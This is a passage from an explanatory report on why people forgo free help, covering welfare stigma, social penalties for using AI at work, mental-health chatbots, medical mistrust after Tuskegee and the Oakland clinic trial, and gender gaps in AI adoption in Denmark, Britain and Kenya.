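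|---|---|---|---|
| Requested an application form | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Submitted an application | 0.53% | 0.66% | 0.73% |

The figures for requests come from the 25,229 households served by the one nonprofit that kept proper records. The reworded postcard clearly led to more applications than no postcard. It led to seven more applications per 10,000 households than the plain postcard, but this could easily be chance, because the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 20 per 10,000.

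Lasky-Fink and Linos also showed the postcards to 622 people with household incomes under $50,000. The reworded version lowered internalised stigma by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. It had no clear effect on fear of others' judgement or on the share who said they would probably apply (75%, compared with 72% for the plain version). In a separate online test, readers found the reworded postcard slightly less credible, perhaps because they don't expect a government office to reassure them.

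Lasky-Fink and Linos also report a difference by race, which they treat as exploratory. Black residents sent in 5% of the applications from households that got no postcard, 17% from those that got the plain one and 26% from those that got the reworded one. Only about a third of applicants had their race on record, or roughly 130 households across all three groups.

Kinder wording can reduce shame a little and attract interest, but nobody has shown that it gets many more people the money. The shame-reducing message in the IRS mailing did not increase claims either, though tax credits carry less stigma than rent assistance. Kinder wording is still worth using because it costs almost nothing once a city has decided to write to people.

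### Why stigma is hard to measure

*Stigma in the System* (Davies, Evans and Cross, 2025) combines a survey of 4,000 British adults with 25 interviews and a decade of data on public attitudes. The charity Turn2us, which campaigns for changes to the benefits system, commissioned the work.

Its results show that the level of stigma depends on whether people are asked about others or about themselves. In the survey, 71% agreed that people shouldn't feel ashamed of claiming what they are entitled to, and 79% would encourage a loved one in financial difficulty to apply. Yet one group, 22% of non-claimants, thought well of claimants and trusted the system but would themselves claim only as a last resort. Older people showed the opposite pattern, with harsher views of claimants but less shame at the idea of claiming.

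Yearly take-up figures also don't distinguish people who are delaying a claim from people who will never make one. Davies and colleagues found that stigma mostly seemed to delay claims, and less often stopped people from applying at all. According to Turn2us' *Stigma in the system* (2025), 33% of claimants waited between two months and a year, and another 21% waited longer. Present bias also causes delay, so a long wait is not in itself evidence of shame.

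Stigma is also hard to separate from other barriers. Turn2us reports that 16% were deterred by fear of judgement, while 21% did not see themselves as benefit claimants. Some of that 21% may have wrongly believed that a job or savings ruled them out, which is an information problem, while others may have found the label humiliating. The 64% of current claimants who say the system seemed to be trying to catch them out are describing both hassle and stigma, because a form that requires proof of every statement takes time and implies that the applicant may be lying.

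Nor can a survey score for shame tell a settled belief in self-reliance from a humiliation that people would gladly be rid of.

In *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, Celhay, Meyer and Mittag study stigma without asking people about shame. They link survey answers to official records to find people who received a benefit but did not report it to the interviewer. Such concealment was less common where more of a person's neighbours took part in the programme, and when taking part was harder for others to see. This is better evidence than a residual like Moffitt's, though it covers only people whose shame did not stop them from claiming. The two findings, about how common and how visible participation is, also help in thinking about AI.

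### Taking advice from AI when someone is watching

Using AI can be embarrassing too, and a hiring experiment shows the harm that embarrassment does. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) recruited 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, workers chose an answer and then saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time. If the two differed, they could change their answer or keep it.

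A human-resources specialist would score the workers, and 30% of them would be invited back at double pay. Some workers learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All of them knew that the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

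| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Visibility made workers ignore good advice. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but this did not make up for the ignored advice because those answers were no more accurate. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their strong track records did not help either.

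A worker who accepted every AI recommendation would have scored 85%. Workers whose AI use was hidden from the evaluator scored almost six points less, and those whose use was visible scored a further 2.7 points lower. Fear of the evaluator therefore accounts for about a third of the visible group's shortfall, and the rest must have another cause, such as overconfidence.

In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own answer. If they expect a penalty for each switch, the threshold falls by the size of that penalty, measured in accuracy. Almog later had some of the workers rate one another and based their pay only on how accurate their chosen partner would be. They still marked down AI use, treating three extra switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer, so the penalty for each switch was about a third of a wrong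 answer. A worker who expected this penalty would keep their own answer whenever they were more than about 52% sure, and would lose accuracy whenever their confidence was between 52% and 85%.

Workers seemed most afraid of looking unsure of themselves. When they could choose one line of praise for their public profile, the share who chose praise for confidence in their own judgement more than doubled if the profile would also reveal their AI use. Part of this increase may come from the instructions, which warned them that heavy AI use might worry employers. In an earlier online experiment, Almog (2025) found that people disregarded AI advice in front of others even with no money at stake.

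People who fear being judged for using AI are partly right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI, and that colleagues do. Participants rated employees who got help from AI as less competent, less diligent and lazier than employees who got help from other sources or none, according to a 2024 poster by Reif and colleagues. The penalty is therefore for using AI rather than for needing help. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

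Other experiments find the same penalty for particular kinds of work. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed that AI had helped with the code, although they all read the same code. Research described in University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* found that people criticize AI use much less for code or schedules than for social tasks, where observers conclude that the person does not care.

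Welfare stigma comes from being poor, while the stigma of asking for help or using AI comes from seeming incompetent or lazy. A well-paid accountant has no reason to fear welfare stigma but plenty of reason to fear seeming incompetent or lazy, because clients pay for her judgement. The two stigmas also arise at different times. Moffitt's flat stigma falls on a person who becomes a claimant, so it keeps people from claiming. Almog's workers faced stigma for each piece of advice they accepted, so it reduced use among people who already had access.

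It is also harder to write an honest letter of reassurance about AI use. A city can truthfully tell tenants that falling behind on rent in a pandemic is not their fault, but an employer who tells staff that nobody will think less of them for using AI may be wrong.

The polling company Gallup finds that the biggest barriers to starting to use AI at work are doubts about its usefulness and its ethics. The evidence above does not show that stigma is the main reason people avoid it.

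### When AI replaces a human judge

AI can also reduce shame. Someone who can't face telling a therapist or a benefits officer about a problem may be able to type it into a chatbot. *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot* reports that, in an American online survey, wanting to avoid the label of mental illness was the only significant positive predictor of chatbot use among distressed people. The same wish usually keeps people away from clinics. But the effects were small, and many responses were discarded because they were careless.

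In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Ash, a chatbot designed for emotional support that was free at the time. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The researchers analysed what 395 people wrote about their experience of therapy or their reasons for never trying it, and coded the answers for shame, poor access and cost.

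| Barrier to human therapy | People who mentioned it | Difference in rated helpfulness (scale of 1 to 5) | Difference in number of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame or stigma | 74 | +0.45 | −20% (not significant) |
| Poor access | 69 | +0.31 | +64% |
| Cost | 96 | +0.13 (not significant) | +70% |

People who mentioned shame found Ash more helpful than others did, but they did not use it more. The uncertainty range is from 39% fewer sessions to 4% more, so a large increase is unlikely. People who could not find or afford a therapist used Ash much more, presumably because they had fewer alternatives.

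The link between shame and perceived helpfulness also appeared only among people who had already seen a therapist. Among the hundred or so who never had, it was close to zero, yet the link should be strongest in this group if Ash were drawing in people whom shame had kept away from all help. The survey included only existing users, so it cannot show how many ashamed people tried Ash because it was not human, or how many were too ashamed to try it. Users can also find Ash helpful without recovering. Some complained that it never challenged them, which may be part of what makes it comfortable.

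In England, several of the National Health Service's talking-therapy services have a chatbot called Limbic Access on their websites that patients can use to refer themselves. It asks for their details, checks their eligibility and gives them standard questionnaires about depression and anxiety. The answers go to the clinic with the referral, according to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, whose authors include some of the tool's developers. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* reports that patients who used the chatbot waited less, dropped out less and recovered more often than those who came by other routes.

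Lower shame could have contributed to this, because patients first disclosed their problems to a machine. But the clinic also received more information before the first appointment, which would help even patients who felt no shame. Patients were not assigned to the chatbot at random, so those who chose it may have already differed from those who didn't. A referral chatbot avoids one weakness of Ash, because it leads to a human therapist.

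### Which AI services stigma holds back

The evidence suggests asking who will see someone use the service and what they will conclude about that person. The answers in the table are predictions, and the last row is based on findings about welfare rather than AI.

| Free AI service | Who may see the use | Likely effect of stigma |
|---|---|---|
| Work assistant with logs that a manager can read | Someone who decides on pay or promotion | Less use, especially for tasks that call for judgement |
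| Help with a condolence letter or an apology | The recipient, if they find out | Less use, or concealed use |
| Private help with debt, benefits or a health worry | Nobody, if people trust the promise of privacy | More claims than a human service would get |
| Chatbot that refers people to a clinic or adviser | Nobody at first, then a professional | More first contacts, with some shame left for the appointment |
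| Assistant offered only to people on benefits | Anyone who learns that they have it | Fewer claims, as with welfare |

The same software can carry more stigma in one setting than in another. A jobseeker might use a chatbot at home to ask about rent arrears but avoid it at a job centre where an adviser can read the conversation. Before advertising the service, an organisation that offers AI to spare people embarrassment therefore has to decide who can read the records.

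Stigma may also be strongest for those who would gain the most. A senior engineer can admit to using AI without anyone doubting their ability, but a new recruit or someone returning to work after a long illness has less of a reputation to rely on. Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for women and older workers. That penalty could contribute to gaps in AI use, though experience, access and the task can also produce them.

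### Offering the service to everyone

If only poor people can use a service, using it marks a person as poor. Opening it to everyone removes that signal. Lasky-Fink and colleagues found that Social Security, the American public pension, carried 0.31 to 0.74 standard deviations less stigma than each of six means-tested programmes. But Americans pay into Social Security during their working lives, so it may carry less stigma because they think they have earned it, rather than because nearly everyone gets it.

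A second experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of eligibility. Four thousand people compared pairs of invented programmes whose features varied at random, and picked the one that carried more stigma. A programme limited to families of three with incomes of up to $10,000 was four to five percentage points more likely to be picked than one with a limit of $58,000. By this measure, wider eligibility reduces stigma only slightly.

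The effect of easier access on shame varied with politics. Conservative respondents were 3.7 points less likely to say they would be ashamed to use a programme with heavy paperwork than one with light paperwork, perhaps because the paperwork seems to prove that recipients deserve the help. Liberals were 3.2 points more likely to say so. A universal service needs no means test, so it spares everyone the hassle but also removes a source of reassurance for some people.

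The cost of making a service universal depends mostly on the cost of each extra user. Suppose that 10,000 of a city's 100,000 residents have low incomes, and 6,000 of them sign up for an AI assistant reserved for them. The city then opens it to everybody, and sign-ups rise to 40,000, including 7,000 people on low incomes. The city has reached 1,000 more low-income residents by serving 34,000 more residents in total.

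| Cost per user | Extra spending | Cost for each extra low-income user |
|---|---|---|
| £5 | £170,000 | £170 |
| £120 | £4,080,000 | £4,080 |

At £5 a person, the wider offer may be worth it, particularly as the city no longer has to check incomes and the other 33,000 people get something too. At £120 a person, the city could do far more for poor residents with the same money. Extending cash benefits to everyone is even harder to justify, because each payment to someone who does not need it costs its full value.

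Making a service universal does much less to reduce the stigma of seeming lazy or incompetent, because that stigma comes from using the service, not from qualifying for it. Even if every employee has an account, a manager who reads the logs can still think less of those who rely on it. The stigma might fade as use spreads. Celhay and colleagues found that people concealed benefits less where more of their neighbours took part, and in Reif and colleagues' hiring task it was non-users who turned AI users away. But familiarity does not always remove the stigma. Almog's freelancers had experience of data work, had just used the AI themselves and knew it was usually right, yet they still marked one another down for following it.

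Employers can encourage AI use before attitudes change by showing evaluators only workers' results. In Almog's study, workers took more of the AI's advice and got more answers right when the evaluator could not see how they had reached their answers. Some jobs need a record of AI use for safety or legal reasons, but someone other than the person who decides on promotions can read it.

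## Mistrust of free care and of AI

Someone who feels no shame and faces little paperwork may still turn down a free offer because they do not believe it. In the claiming model, such doubt lowers q, the chance they give the offer of working as promised. But people may also fear that signing up will leave them worse off than before, for example because the provider passes their details to somebody else. That fear needs a term of its own. A person then claims if

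p × q × V − r × L > H + S

where L is the size of the harm they fear and r is the probability they assign to it. The harm does not depend on qualifying, because an applicant whom the agency rejects has handed over their details too.

The widower in the first example expected £300 of value from a free AI assistant and faced £40 in hassle and stigma. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that a leak of his letters will cost him £3,000, the feared loss is £30 and he still signs up. If he thinks the chance is 10%, the feared loss is £300 and he stays away, even if the form takes no time to fill in.

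### A free clinic in Oakland

In the United States, African American men die younger on average than people in any other large demographic group, and they see doctors less often than white men do. In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) tested whether a doctor's race affects how much preventive care these men accept. In late 2017 and early 2018 they ran a free Saturday clinic in Oakland, California. Fieldworkers recruited 1,374 men at 19 Black barbershops and two flea markets. Each man received up to $25 for filling in a short survey, along with a coupon for a free health screening. Those who came to the clinic got $50 and, if they needed it, a free ride. About half came, and the main results cover 637 of those who did.

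At the clinic, each man sat alone with a tablet that randomly assigned him to a Black or non-Black doctor. All the doctors were men; six were Black and eight were white or Asian American. The patient saw his doctor's name and photograph on the tablet and selected the services he wanted from him: a blood-pressure check, a body mass index (BMI) measurement, and finger-prick tests for diabetes and cholesterol. He was then offered a flu shot, with a randomly set bonus of $0, $5 or $10. The patient could change his choices after meeting the doctor, who had been told to encourage every service.

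| Service | Chosen on the tablet, non-Black doctor | Chosen after meeting a non-Black doctor | Chosen after meeting a Black doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| BMI | 50% | 60% | 76% |
| Diabetes | 37% | 42% | 62% |
| Cholesterol | 35% | 36% | 62% |
| Flu shot, no bonus | 20% | 18% | 28% |

The last column adds the estimated effect of a Black doctor to the column before it. The doctor's race made no clear difference to which services the men chose when they had seen only a photograph, so they were not rejecting non-Black doctors on sight. The gap appeared after they met the doctor in the consulting room.

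With only 14 doctors, one or two unusually persuasive ones could produce a gap by chance. To check this, Alsan and colleagues recalculated the effect for all 3,003 ways of labelling six of them as Black. For the three services that involve a needle or a finger prick, taken together, only 1.7% of the labellings gave an effect as large as the real one. The figure was 25% for blood pressure and 22% for BMI, so the evidence is good for the invasive services and weak for the other two. The Black doctors do not seem to have been better doctors in general, since the two groups did about equally well on medical exam questions and patients gave both nearly perfect ratings.

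The gap between Black and non-Black doctors is still larger for blood tests when only men who had first declined the test on the tablet are compared. This comparison is fairer because most men accepted a blood-pressure check from any doctor, which left less room for improvement. Non-Black doctors persuaded a net 36% or so of the men who had declined the blood-pressure check, and Black doctors about 58%. For the cholesterol test, which required giving blood, the figures were about 2% and 40%. The researchers attribute this to riskier procedures requiring more trust in the person recommending them. The blood tests also took longer, but that was true whichever doctor a man saw.

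The researchers mainly credit better communication. Men seemed to talk more with Black doctors about matters beyond the tests, though this estimate is imprecise. One patient wrote that his doctor had "talked me into getting a flu shot" and discussed conspiracy theories with him. Fifty of the men had said beforehand that they did not trust doctors at all to make decisions for them. After meeting a Black doctor, they were 14 percentage points more likely to take up invasive tests than the men who trusted doctors completely.

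Mistrust did not keep men from coming to the clinic, since those who came and those who stayed away had given similar answers about it in the barbershop survey. The men who came were poorer, less educated and in worse health than those who stayed away. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, the people who called for help with food aid were better off than those who did not. The $50 and the free ride probably explain much of the difference between the two studies.

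Money had less effect once an injection was involved. A $10 bonus raised the share of men choosing a flu shot on the tablet from about 20% to almost 50%, but some of them later backed out, often by reporting a medical reason against it. Black doctors also persuaded about a quarter of the men who had turned down both the shot and the bonus to get the shot.

To copy this result, an agency would need Black doctors to talk with patients. Putting a Black doctor's face on a leaflet would not be enough, since the photograph made no difference, at least among men who had already come. Black male doctors are scarce, as Black men are about 12% of American men but 3% of male doctors. The paper's estimate that Black doctors could close 19% of the gap in heart-disease deaths between Black and white men assumes that there are enough of these doctors and that patients who test positive get treatment and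 follow it.

### The Tuskegee study

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease develops untreated. Survivors later said that doctors had told them they had "bad blood", and that they had believed they were being treated for it. The doctors withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment in the mid-1940s, and discouraged the men from seeking care elsewhere. The men got hot meals and burial payments for taking part. In the model's terms, q was zero and L could be death, so a man who refused this free care out of suspicion would have been right.

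The press exposed the study in 1972. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) tried to measure how the news affected Black men who had not been in the study. They expected a larger effect on those who lived near Tuskegee and so had more in common with the victims. They compared the change in Black men's use of doctors after 1972 with the change among white men, and checked whether the difference was larger closer to Tuskegee. They then repeated the comparison with Black women in place of white men.

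| For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee | Compared with white men | Compared with Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor visits a year by older Black men | 1.29 fewer | 0.97 fewer |
| Death rate of older Black men | about 3.5% higher | about 7% higher |

Alsan and Wanamaker estimate from these figures that the disclosure shortened the life expectancy of Black men aged 45 by up to 1.4 years, or about 35% of the gap between them and white men in 1980.

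The design rules out anything that affected all Black men equally, or everyone in a region equally, but not some other change that affected Black men near Tuskegee in the same years. The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men’s health*, a health-policy blog post, raises this objection and two more. The survey questions about trust in doctors date from 1998, so they cannot show that mistrust rose after 1972. Also, only men reacted, which is odd because Black women knew about the study too. Alsan and Wanamaker partly answer the first objection. Their results hardly changed when they allowed for local unemployment and imprisonment, and when they repeated the analysis with other places at the centre, Tuskegee gave a stronger effect than 92% to 98% of them. This ties the pattern to the area around Tuskegee, but not necessarily to the study.

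*The legacy of Tuskegee and trust in medical care* (Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist, 2005) reports a telephone survey of 277 African American and 101 white adults in Baltimore. The two groups differed in how much they mistrusted medical care, but not in how much they knew about Tuskegee, and knowing about it did not predict mistrust. Brandon and colleagues think the difference more likely comes from wider history and personal experience. *Medical mistrust in racial minorities during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes some of that history, including doctors who tried untested medicines on enslaved people and medical institutions that kidnapped Black people's bodies for teaching.

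This small survey in Baltimore makes Tuskegee a poor explanation for mistrust in general, though it came three decades later and does not refute an effect on older men near Tuskegee in the 1970s. The source of mistrust affects the choice of remedy. Explaining how research rules have changed since 1972 will not reassure someone whose mistrust comes from how a clinic's receptionist treated them last year.

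### Fear of what a claim will reveal

A genuine offer can still be dangerous to accept. American immigration law lets officials refuse permanent residence to someone they expect to depend on public benefits, and successive governments have disagreed about which benefits count. A family with a pending application therefore has to think about who will see its claim for benefits.

Suppose food aid is worth $1,300 a year to the family, and losing the chance of residence would be as bad as losing $50,000. If the family sees a 3% risk of that, the expected loss is $1,500, which is more than the aid is worth. It can then be sensible for the family to stay away even if they think the danger is unlikely, and a letter saying that the risk is small would not be enough to reassure them.

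It is hard to establish how many families make this choice, partly because people who fear officials are also likely to avoid surveys. *Financial stress by design* (Simonse, 2024) reviews 80 studies of unclaimed benefits in rich countries, twelve of which dealt with migrants, and lists mistrust and fear among the barriers identified in the past decade. But its strongest evidence concerns complicated procedures, information and help with claiming. Researchers in the California tax-credit trials suspected such fear among immigrant families, but the trials did not isolate it.

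Promises of confidentiality may not remove this kind of fear. *Scoping Review of Barriers and Facilitators to Recruitment of Black People*, which covers research that uses tissue samples from cancer patients, describes a study in which researchers assured Black patients that their information was protected. Most still worried that it would get out and that they would lose a job or insurance as a result. People who donate tissue get little in return, so a modest fear is enough to stop them, whereas a family short of food might accept more risk. But a promise does little to reassure people when it comes from the organisation they doubt.

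### Worry about AI in Britain

People have other worries about AI besides privacy. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) examines whether concern about AI's effects on society helps explain why women use it less than men. It uses the 2023 and 2024 rounds of a British government survey, which asked a total of 9,172 people how often they used generative AI, such as chatbots, and which risks they thought AI posed. The table gives the share who used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week in 2024.

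| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14.7% | 20.4% |
| Sees a risk to mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% |
| Sees a risk to the climate | 18.7% | 27.8% |
| Sees a risk to data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| Sees a risk to jobs | 11.9% | 18.7% |
| Worries that companies will sell their data | 11.2% | 18.3% |
| Optimistic about AI's effect on society | 28.7% | 33.5% |

Stephany and Duszynski emphasise that the gap in AI use between men and women is widest among people worried about mental health, at more than 19 points. This is because men with this worry use AI far more than other men, while women with it use AI about as much as other women. People who worry about the climate, both men and women, also use AI more than average. Perhaps heavy users have thought more about what AI might do. The idea that worry keeps people from using AI fits better with worries about jobs and personal data,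 where worried women use AI about three points less than women in general.

The paper also trained statistical models to predict who uses AI weekly from people's digital skills, education, occupation and a score for worry about four of these risks. Worry was among the two most useful predictors for women in every age group, but ranked fifth for men under 36. The ranking measures how much a factor helps prediction, not in which direction, so it does not show that worry reduces use. The predictions were also fairly weak. Given one weekly user and one other person, the models correctly identified the weekly user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

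A final analysis paired people from the 2023 survey with similar people from 2024. Among women aged 18 to 35, the 2024 respondent used AI more than her 2023 match in 34% of the pairs where she was more optimistic about its effect on society, compared with 14% of the other pairs. For young men, the figures were 38% and 22%. The difference for men was not statistically significant, but it is close to the difference for women, so this is weak evidence that optimism matters more to women.

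Each survey questioned different people, so the data don't track changes in any one person's views. Optimism may lead people to try AI, using AI may make them optimistic, or an interest in technology may cause both. Stephany and Duszynski say that their results are not causal. Researchers could give some people an assistant with a real privacy guarantee, such as one that stores nothing, and measure whether they use it more than people given the ordinary version.

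AI use differed more by education than by sex. About 23% of graduates used AI weekly, and the paper's figures imply a rate of roughly 13% for everyone else. The gap by social class was much smaller, with about 18% of people in managerial and clerical households using it weekly and roughly 17% of the rest. These figures don't show whether people without degrees trust AI less, have less need of it, or find it harder to use. They also come from early in the spread of AI, so the gaps may have changed.

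### When mistrust is justified

Providers tend to see mistrust as an error that better communication will correct. The Oakland clinic shows why they are sometimes right. Some men believed that flu shots cause sickness, or that unproven remedies would protect them instead. A doctor they could talk to changed some of their minds, to their benefit.

Another patient refused the flu shot out of "fear of being experimented on". He was in an experiment, as Alsan and colleagues acknowledge. He had agreed to join a study, but the researchers had left the flu shot out of their advertising because men in focus groups were afraid of it, and they did not tell patients that they were randomising the doctor's race. These omissions didn't make the shot dangerous, but a man who suspected that the clinic wasn't telling him everything would have been right.

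Mistrust is justified if people would still feel it after learning exactly how the provider behaves, and mistaken if they would not. Mistaken mistrust can still be reasonable. Given the history, a Black man in Oakland had good reason to be wary of strangers offering free medical tests, even though these tests were sound. Calling him irrational would be unfair and would probably confirm his suspicions.

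When people's mistrust is mistaken, the remedy is to have someone they already trust persuade them. Suppose the widower believes that the risk of a costly leak is 10%. If it is really 1%, a librarian who persuades him to sign up makes him £230 better off on average. If it really is 10%, persuading him leaves him £40 worse off on average, however skilled and well-meaning the librarian is. Only the provider can fix that, by making a leak less likely or less harmful.

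A provider should therefore check its own conduct before it recruits anyone to vouch for it. Some evidence supports people's doubts about free AI, including a change of terms in a free offer in India and complaints about how Microsoft introduced its Copilot assistant. Better conduct would mean collecting less data, fixing the terms for as long as the offer lasts, and letting outsiders inspect what happens to users' information. For immigrants, it might mean a law that bars a benefits agency from sharing its records with immigration officials. Commitments like these are more convincing than a reassuring leaflet, which a dishonest provider could also print, because breaking them has consequences for the provider.

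Stephany and Duszynski similarly argue that women's hesitation to use AI may be a reasonable response to real harms, and that men's higher use should not be the standard for judging women. They are right that a lower rate of use is not in itself a failing, but their argument combines two kinds of worry. A woman who fears that a chatbot company will sell her data is protecting herself, and she would no longer have that reason to stay away if the company stopped selling data. A woman who avoids AI because of its effect on the climate or on other people's jobs may trust the provider completely. Her refusal is reasoned, provided her facts are right, and neither a privacy guarantee nor a friendly messenger addresses her concern.

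A provider can ask people who decline its service what they fear and compare their answers with what it does. If a fear is justified, the provider should change the practice behind it; if not, someone outside the provider should correct it, rather than the provider's own chatbot. The most credible messenger is someone free to advise against the offer, such as a librarian or debt adviser who sometimes tells people not to sign up. Paying these advisers for each new user gives people good reason to distrust them.

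## Danish workers and Kenyan entrepreneurs with the same chatbot

Surveys of AI use usually don't separate people who chose not to use a tool from people who never had the chance. A woman who doesn't use a chatbot may distrust it, have little use for it in her job, or have an employer who blocks it. To find out whether gaps in use persist when price and access are the same, researchers have compared workers in the same occupations in Denmark and made identical offers to men and women in Kenya.

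### Eleven occupations in Denmark

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, has a free version. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) draws on a survey of Danish workers conducted between November 2023 and January 2024. Of the 100,000 workers invited, about 18,000 responded. Denmark's statistics office matched their answers to official records of their jobs, earnings, wealth and education, so the comparisons by pay don't rely on self-reported earnings.

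The workers were accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, human-resources staff, IT support staff, journalists, lawyers, marketing staff, office clerks, software developers and teachers. In each of these 11 occupations, a chatbot could halve the time some tasks take. Almost all the workers had heard of ChatGPT, and 41% had used it for work, but only 7% had a paid subscription.

| Comparison within an occupation | Difference in the share who had used ChatGPT for work |
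|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 16 points lower |
| Ten years older | 7 points lower |
| Ten more years in the occupation | 14 points lower |
| Twice the earnings in 2022 | 1.5 points higher |

The earnings gap looks small partly because young workers earn less and use ChatGPT more. Among workers of the same sex and similar age, experience and wealth, those who earned twice as much were nearly six percentage points more likely to use it. Among people in the same occupation, years of schooling and school grades made no difference.

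The gap between men and women was larger and harder to explain. It fell to 14 points when Humlum and Vestergaard compared women with men of similar age, experience, earnings and wealth. It fell to 12 points, about three quarters of the original gap, when the men and women also shared a workplace and had a similar mix of tasks.

### What held the Danish workers back

Most workers already thought ChatGPT was useful. On average, they thought it could halve the time they spent on about a third of their tasks. Women were as optimistic as men, though less sure of their estimates. But when workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only 23% planned to use it within two weeks. Among those who had never tried it, only 3% planned to.

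When the researchers asked why, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Women mentioned training more often than men did, while men more often mentioned their employer's rules and confidential data.

The restrictions made access unequal even though the tool was free. They may also affect men and women differently. *Are women missing out on AI*, an essay reviewing research on gender and AI, describes an experiment by Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson at a Norwegian business school. When students imagined a course that allowed AI, 87% of men and 83% of women expected to use it. When they imagined a ban, 67% of men and 46% of women still expected to use it. These answers measure intentions rather than behaviour, but they suggest that some of the gap exists because men are more likely than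 women to ignore bans.

The request for training is odd, since people use ChatGPT by typing ordinary sentences. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that the request partly reflects a reluctance to try ChatGPT, because workers who had tried it were less likely to ask for training. Even so, 13% of those who had used ChatGPT and thought it could halve the time a task takes said they needed training before using it on the job.

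The survey also included an experiment in which a random group of workers read experts' assessments of how much time ChatGPT could save on their own tasks. This changed their beliefs, and the change persisted in a second survey two weeks later, but they did not use ChatGPT any more than the other workers. The Californian texts about tax credits also reached people without changing what they did. However, two weeks is a short time to change a working habit, and these workers already thought well of ChatGPT. Women responded to the information more than men did, so the gender gap does not come from women ignoring good news about AI.

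Employers seem to matter more. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a second survey of the same occupations in late 2024, with about 25,000 responses. It compares similar workers whose employers took different approaches to chatbots.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot | 57% |
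| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

The rise in use was smallest where employers only provided the tool. Daily use ranged from 7% where employers took none of the three measures to 28% where they took all three. Women were about 12 percentage points less likely than men to have used a chatbot in workplaces without encouragement, and 5 points less likely where employers encouraged it. But encouragement alone may have widened the gender gap in frequent use.

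Nobody assigned these policies at random, and firms that encourage AI may have staff who are already keener to use it. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for firms' size, age and productivity and for workers' tasks, which removes some of this doubt. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern across countries. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used AI in their jobs, compared with 32% in six European countries. Differences in the workforce, in firms and in employers' encouragement account statistically for nearly all of that gap. Training, however, did not predict use in their data. Workers who ask for training may really want permission, or a colleague who shows them how to use the tool.

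### The same offer in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 640 people in Kenya who ran small businesses such as poultry farms, salons and fast-food stalls. A random group got free, unlimited use of an AI business adviser on WhatsApp, the messaging service that nearly 90% of Kenyans use. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and had extra instructions about small Kenyan businesses. The other participants got a standard business guide, and both groups received regular reminders.

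About 15% of the entrepreneurs who were offered the adviser never asked it a business question, and most of the rest asked roughly one a week, even though this group should have been easy to reach. They had answered a Facebook advertisement, passed attention checks and completed three surveys before the offer. The typical participant was 26 and had a college degree, and a third of participants already used ChatGPT every week.

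In a separate paper, *Are women missing out on AI*, Otis and several co-authors report that women were 14% less likely than men to seek the AI adviser's help. They also offered 17,541 Kenyan Facebook users the chance to try ChatGPT, and women were 12% less likely to use it. Jackson (2025), in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*, gives 13.1% from a later version of the paper and describes the offer as help getting ChatGPT.

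These are relative differences. If half the men had accepted, a figure 12% lower would mean 44% of the women.

The same team pooled 16 studies, covering more than 100,000 people in 26 countries, and found women about 25% less likely than men to use generative AI. The Kenyan results show that a gap can persist when men and women get the same offer. They don't show that an equal offer halves the gap, because the pooled figure comes from different people in different countries, and nobody knows how large the gap would have been among these Kenyans without the offer.

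Jackson lists the researchers' explanations for the gap in general. Women report knowing less about AI tools and feeling less confident writing instructions for them. They also give up sooner when the answers are poor, and more often regard using AI as cheating. Worry about AI's risks and fear of being judged may add to this. Even when everyone is offered the same tool, a woman with children to look after may have less time to experiment with it.

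A similar gap appears among students of about the same age on one American campus. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a survey of students at Middlebury College in Vermont in the winter of 2024–25. During term, 89% of men and 79% of women used AI, mostly the free version of ChatGPT. The college also provided premium AI resources, but 90% of students didn't know about them and so couldn't claim them.

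### When asking more does not help

A gap in use matters less if the tool does little good. The AI adviser in Kenya had no detectable effect on revenue and profits overall. Performance rose by about 15% among entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing better than the median, though the evidence for this is weak. It fell by about 8% among the others, and the evidence for that is stronger. Otis and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between men and women.

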